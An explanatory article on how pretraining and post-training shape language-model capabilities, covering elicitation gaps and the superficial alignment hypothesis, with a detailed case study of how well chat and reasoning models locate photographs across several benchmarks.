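# Base models and post-trained models on specialised tasks: does post-training reveal, add or hide capabilities?

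## What base, chat and reasoning models are, and what it means for a model to have a capability

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Given a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Software then picks one, appends it to the sequence and repeats the process. Developers first pretrain the network on trillions of tokens of web pages, code and papers. Post-training then turns it into an assistant that follows instructions, declines some requests and, in many recent systems, works through a problem at length before answering.

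Researchers disagree about how much post-training contributes to a model's abilities. Some think a model acquires nearly all of them in pretraining, and that post-training only makes them usable. Others think post-training, especially reinforcement learning, adds abilities the pretrained model lacked. Post-training may also destroy abilities, or hide them so that they no longer appear in ordinary use. These possibilities matter to developers and regulators who test a model, because they want to know what someone else might later get it to do.

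### How developers make a model

Pretraining has a simple objective. For a text of tokens x₁, x₂, …, the training adjusts the network's parameters to reduce

loss = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

which is small when the model gives high probability to the token that actually came next. Nobody specifies which skills the model should acquire. Anything that helps to predict the next token of a chess commentary or a chemistry paper lowers the loss, so pretraining can leave behind abilities that no one aimed at and no one has listed.

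Most companies keep their training recipes secret, but *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the full recipe for models of 7 and 32 billion parameters, along with the data and checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from every stage. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Mid-training used another 100 billion, selected to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, and deliberately included some instruction data and worked reasoning. A third stage, of 50 or 100 billion tokens, extended the length of text the models could handle. Olmo 3 Base is the result of all three stages.

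Post-training draws on three methods, which Lambert (2025) describes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Supervised fine-tuning keeps the pretraining loss but trains the model on questions paired with good answers, until an answer is the most likely continuation of a question. In preference training, people or another model compare two whole responses to the same prompt, and the developer trains the model to produce responses more like the preferred ones. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) does this through a separate reward model that learns to predict the comparisons, while other methods train on the pairs directly.

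Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses an automatic check instead of human preferences to score a model's answers. The model attempts a mathematics problem or a programming task several times, a program tests each result, and the update makes the token choices of the successful attempts more likely. No one has to supply a worked solution. RLVR is central to the dispute over whether post-training reveals or adds capabilities because it can look like either. The reward can only reinforce answers that the model already produces occasionally, which looks like bringing out an existing ability, but over thousands of updates the range of answers it produces can change greatly.

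Ettinger and colleagues trained several models from one base model. Olmo 3 Instruct answers directly, so the following sections call it a chat model. Olmo 3 Think is a reasoning model because it writes a long chain of thought, the intermediate text before the final answer. Both were trained with all three methods. Olmo 3 RL-Zero was trained with RLVR directly from the base model, without the first two methods. For the 32-billion-parameter Think model, producing the base model took about 47 days and post-training took about 9.

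### One prompt, three kinds of model

Lambert shows the difference between a base model and a chat model with the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base continues with "George W. Bush, the governor of Florida in 2006 was Jeb Bush", then moves on to an executive order, a gambling law deadline, plant breeders' rights and a 2009 calendar entry. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, replies in two sentences that Bush was president in 2006 and held office from January 2001 to January 2009. A reasoning model would typically write out its reasoning first (Bush won the 2004 election, so his second term covers all of 2006) and then give much the same reply.

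All of these outputs contain the right name. The base model would pass if the grader checked for the name at the start, but fail if the grader required a short, complete answer. The problem gets worse on hard questions, because the base model treats a bare question as text to continue, and on the web an exam question is often followed by another one.

Examples in the prompt fix much of this. In *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI*, Bonial, Torgbi and Tayyar Madabushi (2026) gave Llama 3 70B Base the line "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =", and it answered 12. The prompt shows the rule, which is to add the numbers and then add one more, only through the two solved cases. They also point to logic puzzles, such as working out the order of five books on a shelf, that base models fail when given the puzzle alone but can solve when the prompt starts with solved puzzles. Instruction-tuned models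 can work out the task from its wording, without solved examples.

So a test that gives every model the same bare question penalises the base model for its manner of responding. But giving solved examples only to the base model may overstate its ability, because the examples carry information about the task as well as the format. For a fair test, testers should give each model the kind of prompt it handles best and report what that prompt contained.

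### Two uses of "base model"

In research on training, a base model is the checkpoint at the end of pretraining and mid-training, such as Olmo 3 Base. In commentary on commercial systems, the term often means the model that a company turned into a reasoning model. AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models*, a guide written before GPT-5 came out, lists GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.5 as OpenAI's recent base models and guesses from prices and knowledge cutoffs which reasoning model came from which. The guide notes in a footnote that these "aren't literally raw pre-trained models", because they have had some instruction tuning, RLHF or similar, which it estimates is probably under 5% of total training compute.

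A small share of compute need not mean a small effect. Lambert puts the post-training of DeepSeek R1, the model that made RLVR famous, at only about 5% of overall compute: 147,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning against 2.8 million for pretraining. By the guide's yardstick R1 would nearly count as a base model itself. (AI Futures Project gives around 20% for R1, which says something about how soft these figures are.)

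From here on, "base model" means the checkpoint from before post-training, so GPT-4o is a chat model. The distinction affects what a comparison can show. If GPT-4o does almost as well on some task as a reasoning model that OpenAI built from it, reasoning training probably added little on that task. But we still don't know whether the base model could do the task, because the earlier fine-tuning and preference training might have taught the ability, brought it out, or damaged it in both models. The 2025 claim that "base models" locate photographs almost as well as reasoning models is a comparison of this sort. Learning what post-training as a whole did requires testing the base model, and for most leading commercial models only the developer has it.

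### Capability and the elicitation gap

A model's usual behaviour is a poor guide to its capabilities. For example, a chat model may refuse a question but answer it in full when the prompt is reworded. The essay *When does capability elicitation bound risk* describes capabilities as skills, as opposed to propensities, though its author admits having no precise way to separate the two.

*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) formally defines a capability using a distribution of questions and a distribution of prompts chosen for the model being tested. The model has the capability if its average score over both stays clearly above a baseline, even under small rewordings. Because the prompts can differ between models, a base model can be given examples. The consistency requirement excludes lucky successes, such as a program that picks tokens at random and happens to print a correct proof. The paper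 calls a capability latent if prompting or steering (altering the network's internal activations as it runs) can bring it out, and absent if the model needs explicit training to acquire it.

It is hard to separate bringing out an ability a model already has from teaching it a new one, because evaluators use training to do the former too. *Generalization Analogies* (2023) defines capability as the score a model reaches after the best available intervention, including fine-tuning. It limits fine-tuning to 650 examples to distinguish it from full training, though the exact limit is somewhat arbitrary.

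Elicitation is the general name for getting a model to show an ability it has, whether by prompting, repeated sampling, tools or further training. The elicitation gap is the best score that elicitation could reach minus the score that a test recorded:

gap = max S(M, e) − S(M, e₀)

where S(M, e) is the score of model M under method e, the tester used method e₀, and the maximum runs over all the methods that count. Some limit on those methods is necessary. With unlimited training allowed, a great many networks would reach a great many scores, and the gap would measure the training. METR (2024), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, sets the limit in its elicitation guidelines at "plausible amounts of post-training enhancement". Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sets it at the effort a motivated bad actor would make, and concedes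 that there is no clear boundary, since some further improvement will always be possible.

Elicitation can make a large difference to a model's measured performance. The Google DeepMind paper cites work by Glazunov and Brand, who raised performance on a cybersecurity benchmark by up to 20 times with tools, chain of thought and other techniques. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), METR found that changes in elicitation affected results on certain agentic tasks much more than moving from one model version to another did. *Frontier Lag* concludes that a capability claim that doesn't describe the elicitation used is a claim about one test configuration.

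Only one of the two terms in the formula, the recorded score, is ever observed. The best reachable score is a maximum over all possible methods, including many that no one has tried and some that no one has invented. Further attempts can raise the best score found so far, but they cannot show that nothing better exists, so a measured score is only a lower bound on the best reachable one. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) applies this to safety testing, arguing that a model's failure on a test is not, on its own, strong evidence that it lacks the capability.

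The bound has exceptions, because a score can overstate a model's capability. Random guessing scores 25% on average on a four-option test, and a model can repeat answers that were in its training data. If a tester tries fifty prompts on the test questions and reports the best result, that result is partly luck. For this kind of reason, METR has evaluators tune their methods on separate development tasks. METR's *Autonomy evals guide* also warns that evaluators can overestimate capability by wrongly dismissing a failure as superficial.

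### Four things post-training may do to an ability

Post-training may add, hide or erase an ability, or make it easier to show. One training run can do all of these to different abilities, so a model's average score across many tests is weak evidence of what happened to any one of them.

| Effect | Base model | Post-trained model | Observation that would tell it apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier to show | Often fails on a bare question | Succeeds on a bare question | Examples, repeated sampling or a very small adjustment lift the base model to a similar score |
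| Added | Fails | Succeeds | Strong elicitation leaves the base model near chance; success comes only with training that teaches the skill |
| Hidden | Succeeds | Fails or refuses | A new prompt or brief fine-tuning restores the score, with far less data than a model without the ability needs to learn it |
| Erased | Succeeds | Fails | Elicitation fails, and relearning takes about as much data as learning from scratch |

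People disagree about where the boundary lies between "easier to show" and "added". *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sorts tasks by the probability that a model solves them in one attempt. Tasks below one threshold are practically impossible, tasks above another are reliably solvable, and there is a wide band between. If a base model solves a problem 1% of the time, a single test will almost always record a failure, but a hundred independent attempts will include at least one success with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Training that raises the 1% to 90% has made the ability easier to show. That description seems strained if the starting probability was one in a billion, but the arithmetic gives no cutoff for when it stops being right.

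Long tasks make it harder to say whether a model has a capability. If a base model gets each step of a ten-step problem right 60% of the time, it solves the whole problem in about 0.6% of attempts. If training raises the rate for each step to 95%, the model solves it in about 60%. From the same numbers, one person could say that training improved ten skills the model already had, and another that the model can now solve a problem it could not solve before.

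It is also hard to tell whether a capability is hidden or erased. METR's guidelines distinguish spurious failures, such as refusals that a little fine-tuning is likely to remove, from real failures with no obvious fix, but METR says it has not tested whether these are natural categories. If fine-tuning restores a lost score, it may have uncovered the old ability or taught it again. Telling these apart requires a control in which a comparable model that never had the ability gets the same fine-tuning. If nothing restores the score, the ability may be gone, or no one may have found the right method yet, so failed attempts can support calling an ability "erased" or "absent" but can't prove it.

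### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The current debate goes back largely to *LIMA*, by Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023). Their superficial alignment hypothesis is that a model acquires its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment (here, roughly, post-training) teaches it which formats to use with people. If so, a few examples should be enough to align a model. They made the LIMA model by fine-tuning LLaMA 65B on 1,000 chosen prompts and responses, without preference training or reinforcement learning. Human judges then compared one response from each model to each of 300 prompts. They rated LIMA's response as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and as good as or better than that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, in 65%.

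That is impressive for 1,000 examples, but it is weak evidence for a general claim about capabilities. The test prompts came from an internet forum and from the researchers themselves, and preferences between two answers reflect style as well as substance. GPT-4 and LIMA were also pretrained differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of post-training. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) makes the related criticism that this line of work shows light methods can achieve some degree of alignment but does not measure how much of alignment is superficial.

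Lambert calls the hypothesis wrong. He argues that training on a few thousand examples improves chat evaluations but often doesn't improve harder capabilities, whereas reinforcement learning on mathematics problems can get a base model to write full chains of thought and score higher on a range of reasoning tests. Yet he has long described post-training as elicitation. He compares the base model to the chassis of a racing car, and post-training to the improvements a good team makes to the car during the season. His example is OLMoE Instruct, a small open model whose benchmark average rose from 35 to 48 when its developers changed little except the post-training. That rise is consistent with elicitation, but equally consistent with the new post-training having taught the model new capabilities. Lambert now expects the elicitation view to hold only for light post-training, as reinforcement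 learning takes a growing share of compute.

Part of the disagreement is about undefined terms. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) tries to replace them with a quantity, the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task when it has access to the model's weights. Any data, prompt or new parameters the program uses count towards its length. In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is that pretraining makes short programs sufficient for many tasks that would otherwise need very long ones. In tests on mathematics, translation and instruction following, programs as small as 151 kilobytes could adapt models of 3 to 32 billion parameters to perform strongly on some of the tasks.

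The comparison of checkpoints complicates that result. Strong performance first became reachable after pretraining, but reaching it in full typically took programs of megabytes to gigabytes. After post-training, far shorter programs reached the same level. These lengths are upper bounds, because no procedure can compute the shortest program and a better search might find a shorter one. The base model may therefore be closer to strong performance than the figures suggest. Still, a gigabyte is large compared with the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model, which occupy about 14 gigabytes at two bytes each. If a task really does need an extra gigabyte, the base model was probably missing more than the right format.

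## Comparisons of released models at locating photographs

The claim that "base models" locate photographs almost as well as reasoning models arose from an argument over o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025. Soon afterwards, the journalist Kelsey Piper posted a picture of a beach showing little besides sand, surf, a kite and a grey sky. She reported that o3 had identified the exact spot, Marina State Beach in Monterey, California. Sceptics suspected that the image file might have contained coordinates, or that o3 might have used information from earlier conversations or her internet address.

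Scott Alexander tried to rule this out in *Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He gave o3 one scene from Google Street View and several old photographs that had never been online, with a long prompt that Piper had written and thought very helpful. He took screenshots, re-saved them to strip out hidden data and flipped them left to right. o3 identified the right region for a featureless plain on the Texas–New Mexico border, with a guess about 110 miles from the true point, and correctly located a pile of rocks near Gorak Shep in Nepal. It also failed several times, guessing Ohio for a dorm room in California and the Pacific Northwest for a close-up of a Michigan lawn. It guessed the Ganges for a brown patch of the Mekong, and listed the Mekong fourth.

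GeoGuessr is an online game in which players see a random Street View scene and mark on a map where they think it is. Simon Willison's *o3 Beats a Master-Level Geoguessr Player* relays an account of a five-round match between o3 and Sam Patterson, who ranks just below the game's top division. Patterson's guess was closer in three rounds, but o3 narrowly won the match because it won the other two by larger margins. When Patterson planted false coordinates in an image file, o3 noticed that they didn't fit the scenery. Alexander thought the match was too easy to settle much, since about half the images had signs with place names.

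Alexander's *Highlights From The Comments On AI Geoguessr*, on Astral Codex Ten, collects mixed results from readers who tried their own pictures. The most thorough reader gave o3 ten photographs. It placed four within about 3 km, including a resort in Costa Rica, but misidentified central Illinois as Japan (10,500 km away) and Buffalo as South Wales. This reader concluded that o3 did best at tourist destinations, where many people take pictures, and Alexander thought this was the most useful rule of thumb. Another reader's photograph of mountains in Kyrgyzstan was misidentified as Colorado.

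### The dispute over where the skill came from

Daniel Kang, a computer scientist, argued in the comments that none of this should change anyone's view of AI very much. Specialised systems with enough training data had beaten people at narrow tasks since AlphaGo in 2016, he said, and some Stanford students had already built one that beat a professional GeoGuessr player. *PIGEON* (Haas, 2024) presents such a system, trained only on Street View panoramas, as the first computer vision model to reliably beat the game's most experienced players. Kang also argued that OpenAI had probably trained o3 on something like GeoGuessr. OpenAI trains its reasoning models with RLVR, which needs tasks with answers that a program can check, and he thought the company was probably using every such task it could think of. Guessing a location is an obvious candidate, because the web has many photographs with coordinates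 attached and the reward can be a simple function of distance.

If Kang is right, post-training added all or much of the skill, and o3's performance is no evidence of general intelligence. Alexander found the argument plausible but objected that "base models like GPT-4o and GPT-4.1" came close to the reasoning models on the DeepGuessr leaderboard. He expected those models to have had less post-training, probably not enough to include GeoGuessr.

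The small gap between the two models on DeepGuessr suggests that training a model to reason at length adds little to its ability to locate photographs. Both are chat models, so the comparison doesn't show whether GPT-4o learned this skill in pretraining or in its chat training.

Alexander also guesses that chat training probably did not include GeoGuessr, which may well be correct, but the training details are private. One reader of Astral Codex Ten, who had worked with a team that tested GPT-4o on the game in 2024, reported that it could already do everything in Alexander's post, and was even more accurate when told not to write out a chain of thought. The reader hypothesised that a model pretrained on images and text together can do this without any special post-training. Another reader replied that companies may have been training their models, including chat models, on GeoGuessr-style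 problems for some time. GPT-4o's good scores are consistent with both explanations.

### Scores and distances

How close the chat models came also depends on the scale. GeoGuessr awards up to 5,000 points for a guess, and most of the leaderboards borrow its system. *PRIV-LOC*, a demonstration by Grainge, Waheed and colleagues, and *GeoGuessBench*, a small independent leaderboard, both give the formula as

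score = 5000 × e^(−d/1492.7)

where d is the distance in kilometres between the guess and the true location. Every 15 km costs about 1% of the score. A guess 1 km away earns 4,997 points and a guess 25 km away earns 4,917, so finding the right street is worth hardly more than finding the next town. Half the points are gone at about 1,035 km, and a guess 8,000 km away, on the wrong continent, earns about 24. (*GeoGuessBench* tells visitors that 750 km earns about 2,500 points. By its own formula the figure is about 3,025.)

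The scale suits a game because it spreads out the scores of ordinary players, who often miss by a thousand kilometres. Strong models mostly get the right country, so the scale compresses the differences between them.

Alexander reported that o1, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model, came first on DeepGuessr, with Google's Gemini and o3 close behind. On another leaderboard, GeoBench, Gemini was ahead of o3, and the models were about level with professional players, depending on whether median or mean scores were compared. According to Epoch AI's *GeoBench* page, the test uses five maps made by GeoGuessr players, one of which has user-uploaded photographs instead of Street View scenes. The model is prompted to look for visual clues and to give coordinates and a country. The score decays exponentially with distance, as in the game.

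Two other tests give distances for some of the same OpenAI models, and the gap between models is quite different in each. *Evaluating Precise Geolocation Inference Capabilities of Vision Language Models* (Jay, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) used 1,602 Street View images from 88 countries, collected shortly before o3 came out. The median error was 216 km for GPT-4o and 183 km for o1. The formula converts these to about 4,326 and 4,424 points, a difference of 2%. GPT-4o named the right country for 82.6% of the images and o1 for 84.5%. The gap in mean error was wider, at 877 km against 681 km, because a few very distant guesses have a large effect on a mean.

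On these figures a chat model really was almost as good as a reasoning model. But Jay and colleagues told every model to describe its reasoning and the visual clues before guessing, so GPT-4o was reasoning in writing too. Their comparison is between a model that OpenAI trained to reason at length and one that merely received an instruction to reason. (They also use "base models" for chat models, so Alexander's usage was hardly eccentric.)

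*GeoGuessBench* gave 15 models four Street View images per location, facing north, east, south and west. The reasoning model o3 averaged 4,671 points. The chat models came close, with GPT-4o at 4,275 (92% of o3's score) and GPT-4.1 at 4,192 (90%). But their average errors were nearly five times as large, at 698 km for GPT-4o and 687 km for GPT-4.1, against 143 km for o3.

### Anthropic's test of September 2026

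The largest recent test, in Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), uses ordinary photographs. Anthropic included it because spies and stalkers can find people by working out where photographs were taken. It took 6,000 photographs from a public collection of Flickr images with precise location tags, removed those that nobody could place, such as extreme close-ups, and balanced the rest by continent. The models had no tools, metadata or image search. Anthropic tested four of its own Claude models and a group of open-weight models, the newest of which was Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

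Anthropic had no human results on these photographs, so as a proxy it used figures that Haas reported from 458 multi-round GeoGuessr duels. The table's last column applies the GeoGuessr formula to each median error.

| Model or group of players | Median error | Within 1 km | Points at the median error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 37.0 km | 23.7% | 4,878 |
| Mythos 5 | 47.2 km | 23.1% | 4,844 |
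| Champion Division players (top 0.01%) | 151 km | – | 4,519 |
| Master Division players | 174 km | – | 4,450 |
| Opus 5 | 181 km | 18.0% | 4,429 |
| Sonnet 5 | 384 km | 9.9% | 3,866 |
| Kimi K3 | 385 km | 16.7% | 3,863 |
| Gold Division players | 1,714 km | – | 1,586 |

Opus 5's median error is about five times that of Mythos Preview, but their scores differ by only 10%, so a reader of a points leaderboard might easily take Opus 5 to be almost as good. The last column gives the score at each model's median distance. A model's mean score would almost certainly be lower, because a perfect guess scores only 122 points more than a median of 4,878, while a guess on the wrong continent scores close to zero. The last column therefore can't be compared with the averages on *GeoGuessBench*.

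Comparing the models by the share of photographs they placed within 1 km, instead of by median error, changes both their order and the size of the gaps between them. Mythos Preview got within 1 km about a third more often than Opus 5, a much smaller advantage than it has in median error. Kimi K3 and Sonnet 5 have practically the same median error, but Kimi K3 got within 1 km about 1.7 times as often as Sonnet 5 and came close to Opus 5. Kimi K3 may know certain places very well and do badly elsewhere, which could explain the difference.

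Anthropic concluded that the best models are approaching superhuman ability at placing outdoor photographs. The human comparison is rough, because the players saw Street View scenes rather than Flickr photographs and could pan and move around, which gave them more information than the models had. Experts have kept a lead where people and models worked from the same images. In a Georgia Tech test of 500 scenes, a team that included the GeoGuessr world champion reached 96% accuracy, against 90% for the best model. The models in that test, which included GPT-5, were older, but *GeoGuesser Bench* (2026) also found experts ahead when the task involved exploring the scene. It tested 23 models on 282 Street View tasks and took its human reference from world championship rounds. The models with the most knowledge of places were not always the best at exploring.

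The Flickr collection is public, including its location tags, so a model might have seen the test photographs in training. Anthropic also tested the models on images from after their knowledge cutoff and found a similar distribution of results. This is good evidence that the models were not relying on memorised coordinates for particular pictures. It does not show whether Anthropic or anyone else had trained a model to locate other photographs.

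Anthropic writes that the jump from Opus to the Mythos models "seems to stem from improvements in world knowledge and vision". Its example is a photograph of a pub called the Stag's Head, which Mythos 5 correctly placed in Cape Town. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 got stuck on a better-known pub of the same name in New Zealand. Sonnet 5 answered Wellington, and Opus 5 answered Melbourne after much confused reasoning.

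If the attribution is right, it favours the view that this skill comes mostly from pretraining, where models learn most of their facts about obscure places. Extra reasoning didn't make up for a fact that Opus 5 apparently lacked. But a few transcripts are weak evidence. Anthropic may have changed the network size, pretraining data and post-training together between these models, and it did not report a test that varied only one of them. Better vision could also come from any stage of training. All the models in the table had been post-trained, so the results cannot show what any of them could do before that.

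### Newer models that did worse

OpenAI's newer models were not better than its older ones at locating photographs, although every company's newer models should be if this skill were a by-product of general ability. Bellingcat, a group of investigative journalists who often need to find out where a picture was taken, ran 500 tests in June 2025 on 25 of its own holiday photographs. OpenAI's o4-mini-high, a small reasoning model set to think for longer, did best. Two months later Bellingcat tested 24 models, including the new GPT-5, on the same photographs except five that it had since published, and graded each answer from 0 to 10.

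*Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation*, a Bellingcat report reprinted by the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN), calls GPT-5 a considerable downgrade from o4-mini-high, even in its "Thinking" mode. In one test, o4-mini-high had named a city street with skyscrapers behind it, while GPT-5 Thinking chose the wrong country. Bellingcat also ran the five hardest photographs through the expensive GPT-5 Pro, which did no better than o4-mini-high. Most older models had placed a photograph of Noordwijk, a Dutch seaside town, in another Dutch resort with a Ferris wheel, but GPT-5 Thinking and Pro placed it in France.

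Tests with twenty holiday photographs, or only five, are small, but tests with other images also found some newer models locating photographs less accurately than older ones. On *GeoGuessBench*, GPT-5.2 averaged 4,036 points, below both o3 and the much older GPT-4o. Goedecke, in *The famous o3 "GeoGuessr" prompt did not work*, measured median errors of 83 km for o3, 163 km for GPT-5.4 and 157 km for GPT-5.5. Anthropic's Mythos 5 also had a slightly larger median error than the earlier Mythos Preview.

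This pattern gives Kang's explanation some support, since one would expect it if OpenAI had trained o3 and o4-mini to locate photographs and then dropped that training from later models. Such training could also account for o4-mini's score of 4,659 points on *GeoGuessBench*, which nearly matched o3 and easily beat GPT-4o, while the small chat model GPT-4o mini scored only 3,843. A small network has less room for facts about places, so something other than stored knowledge probably raised o4-mini's score. Better use of the clues in the image would also explain it, and reasoning training might teach that without including any geography.

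GPT-5's decline could have other causes. OpenAI may have built it on a different pretrained network with weaker vision or less knowledge of places, or set it to spend less effort on each question. The *GeoGuessBench* results offer some support for the effort explanation, since GPT-5.2 answered in 3 seconds on average, while o3 took more than 10. But xAI's Grok 4 took 145 seconds and scored only 4,040, so a long response time alone doesn't ensure a high score.

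### What the leaderboards leave uncontrolled

Measuring the effect of post-training requires comparing models that differ only in their post-training. Released models on a leaderboard differ in nearly every respect, including size. On *GeoGuessBench*, the larger and more expensive Claude models score higher, with 3,304 points for Haiku 4.5, 3,739 for Sonnet 4.5 and 4,461 for Opus 4.6. However, Google's cheap Gemini 3 Flash came within 14 points of Gemini 3 Pro. Neither Anthropic nor Google publishes the size of its models, so outsiders cannot correct for it.

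Closed models from large companies also tend to beat open ones. *Where on Earth?* (2025), which let models search the web, found that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 56.3%, while the best open-weight model, GLM-4.5V, scored 34.7%. Most others were close to the 18.5% expected from chance. The paper concludes that the task needs more specialised abilities than general reasoning or web access. But the closed models probably differ from the open ones in size, data and post-training, so we can't tell from this gap which abilities are missing or when a model would acquire them.

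Pretraining data matter because a model can hardly recognise a kind of landscape that it has rarely seen. *From Pixels to Places* (2025) tested ten models and found that they did better in North America and Western Europe than in regions with less coverage. Readers of Astral Codex Ten noticed the same tendency when o3 correctly located the resort in Costa Rica but placed a photograph of Kyrgyzstan in Colorado. Two models with identical post-training could therefore score differently because one company had collected more photographs of Central Asia, and the choice of test locations can then decide which looks better. Jay and colleagues, for instance, took their images from within 10 km of city centres and noted that Street View covers Russia, China and Africa poorly.

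Image resolution can also distort these comparisons. *GeoGuessBench* used pictures of 800 by 600 pixels, and companies resize images by their own rules before the network receives them. Landmarks remain recognisable in small images, and one reader of Astral Codex Ten reported that GPT-4o recognised a replica of the Eiffel Tower in Hangzhou, China, from a heavily shrunken screenshot. But distant lettering, which is often the best clue, becomes unreadable. A model that can read a shop sign because it received a sharper image may appear to have more geographical knowledge.

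Willison (2025) reports Patterson's explanation that Street View pictures come in "generations" taken with different cameras. The second generation has low resolution, for example, and the third has a distinctive blur around the car. Since coverage differs between countries, a player or a model can narrow down the location from picture quality alone. A model trained on Street View would learn to do this, but the skill is useless for holiday photographs. A model's rank on *GeoGuessBench* may therefore be a poor guide to its rank on Anthropic's Flickr images or Bellingcat's holiday photographs.

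Tools can matter as much as the choice of model. Jay and colleagues let GPT-4o turn the Street View camera and guess again, and by the fifth guess its mean error had fallen by 28%. Giving it results from Google's reverse image search raised the mean error from 793 to 1,470 km. Google's AI Mode, a search product that runs on a version of Gemini 2.5, was the overall winner of Bellingcat's second trial and did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research. The two products presumably connect similar networks to different search software. In ChatGPT, o3 could also zoom in on an image and search the web, so the results of people who tried it there don't isolate what the network had learned.

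Refusals and unusable answers distort average scores. *Unlocking Zero-Shot Geospatial Reasoning via Indirect Rewards* (2025) reports that Llama-3.2-90B, an open model from Meta, responded in only about 46% of cases on one geolocation benchmark. If missing answers count as wrong, the score partly measures willingness to answer; if they are left out, it covers only the photographs the model attempted, which may be the easy ones. *GeoGuessBench* leaves them out, and the reasoning models it tested produced unreadable answers more often than the others. Fifteen models and 100 locations should give 1,500 predictions, but the site lists 1,360 and describes the ranking as covering 73 locations.

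The effect could be large enough to matter for the 2025 claim. If o3's average of 4,671 came from 90 locations, and it would have averaged 2,500 points on ten hard ones it failed to answer properly, its score over all 100 would be 4,454. Its lead over GPT-4o would then shrink from 396 points to 179. This example is hypothetical, but someone with the raw predictions could find the real figures by comparing the models only on locations that both had answered.

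Small samples also make the rankings less certain. According to Epoch AI, the GeoBench team tested most models on 100 images of its main map but some of the more expensive ones, which were often reasoning models, on as few as 20. With Anthropic's 6,000 photographs, a score of 23.7% of guesses within 1 km has a standard error of about half a percentage point, so even there the small difference between Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 could be chance. The standard error would be about 4 points with 100 photographs and 9.5 with 20. *GeoGuessBench* also tested each model only once on each location. Jay and colleagues report the same median error, to a hundredth of a kilometre, for Claude 3 Opus and the much smaller Claude 3 Haiku, which is probably a copying error.

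Larger samples and better record-keeping would fix some of these problems, but they would not reveal whether a company had trained its model on the task. *Unlocking Zero-Shot Geospatial Reasoning via Indirect Rewards* shows how much such training could help. Its Geo-R1, a model with 7 billion parameters that its developers trained for geospatial reasoning, outscored models with 90 billion. If one company on a leaderboard had done something similar and another had not, the difference in their scores would be weak evidence of how reasoning models and chat models differ in general. A model can also get such training during pretraining, because web pages often put a photograph next to the name of the place it shows.

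Reading a model's chain of thought won't reveal whether its ability to recognise a place came from pretraining or from later practice. Alexander noticed that o3 seemed to jump to the Llano Estacado, the Texas–New Mexico plain, on too little evidence. *GeoRC* (2026), the benchmark that came out of the Georgia Tech test, compared models' explanations with 800 that experts had written for the same scenes. Large closed models such as GPT-5 rivalled the experts at finding the location but were worse at giving reasons that someone else could check. So a model may recognise a place in some way that its chain of thought doesn't capture.

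The Astral Codex Ten reader who suspected hidden training also proposed testing Molmo, a vision model from the Allen Institute for AI. Molmo's training data are known, so anyone can check whether they contain GeoGuessr-style problems. If they don't, Molmo's score would show how well a model can locate photographs without training on such problems. The test would not reveal how OpenAI trained o3, and Molmo has also been post-trained.

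## Geolocation experiments that change one thing at a time

Researchers who train a model themselves can avoid most of the problems with leaderboards by testing it on the same photographs before and after a round of training and attributing the difference to the training. Four research groups have done this with open models, and their results give a rough idea of how much post-training aimed at geolocation can add.

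Three of the groups began with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba that accepts images and text. Their papers call it the base model, but two of them specify the Instruct version, which Alibaba had already post-trained as a chat model, and the third presumably used the same one. The fourth group used a smaller Qwen model and Google's Gemma 3 27B, both instruction-tuned. These experiments therefore measure what further post-training does to a chat model. None of the four groups reports a result for a checkpoint known to come from before post-training. Such a checkpoint could be tested by showing it a few photographs with their coordinates, then a new photograph, and letting it continue the pattern.

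### Four ways to train a model to locate photographs

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Recognition through Reasoning*, used reinforcement learning on 33,000 social media photographs to produce a model called GLOBE. For each photograph the model wrote several answers, and the training favoured those that scored above the group's average. One reward depended on the place names in the answer:

reward = 0 for the wrong country, 1 − α for the right country but the wrong city, 1 for both right

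where α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the city counts. A second reward went to reasoning that mentioned things actually present in the picture, and a third concerned whether anyone could locate the picture at all.

Geo-R1, the model in *Unlocking Zero-Shot Geospatial Reasoning via Indirect Rewards*, was trained less directly. Its developers first fine-tuned Qwen on 12,646 chains of thought that o3 had written about pictures of 16 cities. They then gave the model a street panorama and five satellite images, and rewarded it for picking the image of the same spot, never for naming a place. The wrong options came from the same city, so recognising the city did not help.

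*GeoAgent* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used human reasoning instead. Geographers and experienced players of location games explained how they would place about 6,000 pictures, and public game guides supplied about 4,000 more explanations. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen on these, then trained it with reinforcement learning on 20,000 street-view images. The largest part of the reward was exp(−d/200), where d is the error in kilometres, so a guess 200 km away earned 37% of the maximum. GeoGuessr's scoring formula has the same shape but falls much more slowly with distance. Daniel Kang's argument about o3 depends on this kind of reward. The training needed only eight graphics processors, so OpenAI could easily have done something similar, though that is no evidence that it did.

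*GeoLocSFT* (Yi and Shan, 2025) used no reinforcement learning. Yi and Shan had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write detailed geographical descriptions of about 2,700 street-level images, including why each image could not come from similar-looking places. They then fine-tuned their two models on these descriptions and the images' coordinates, in one pass through the data.

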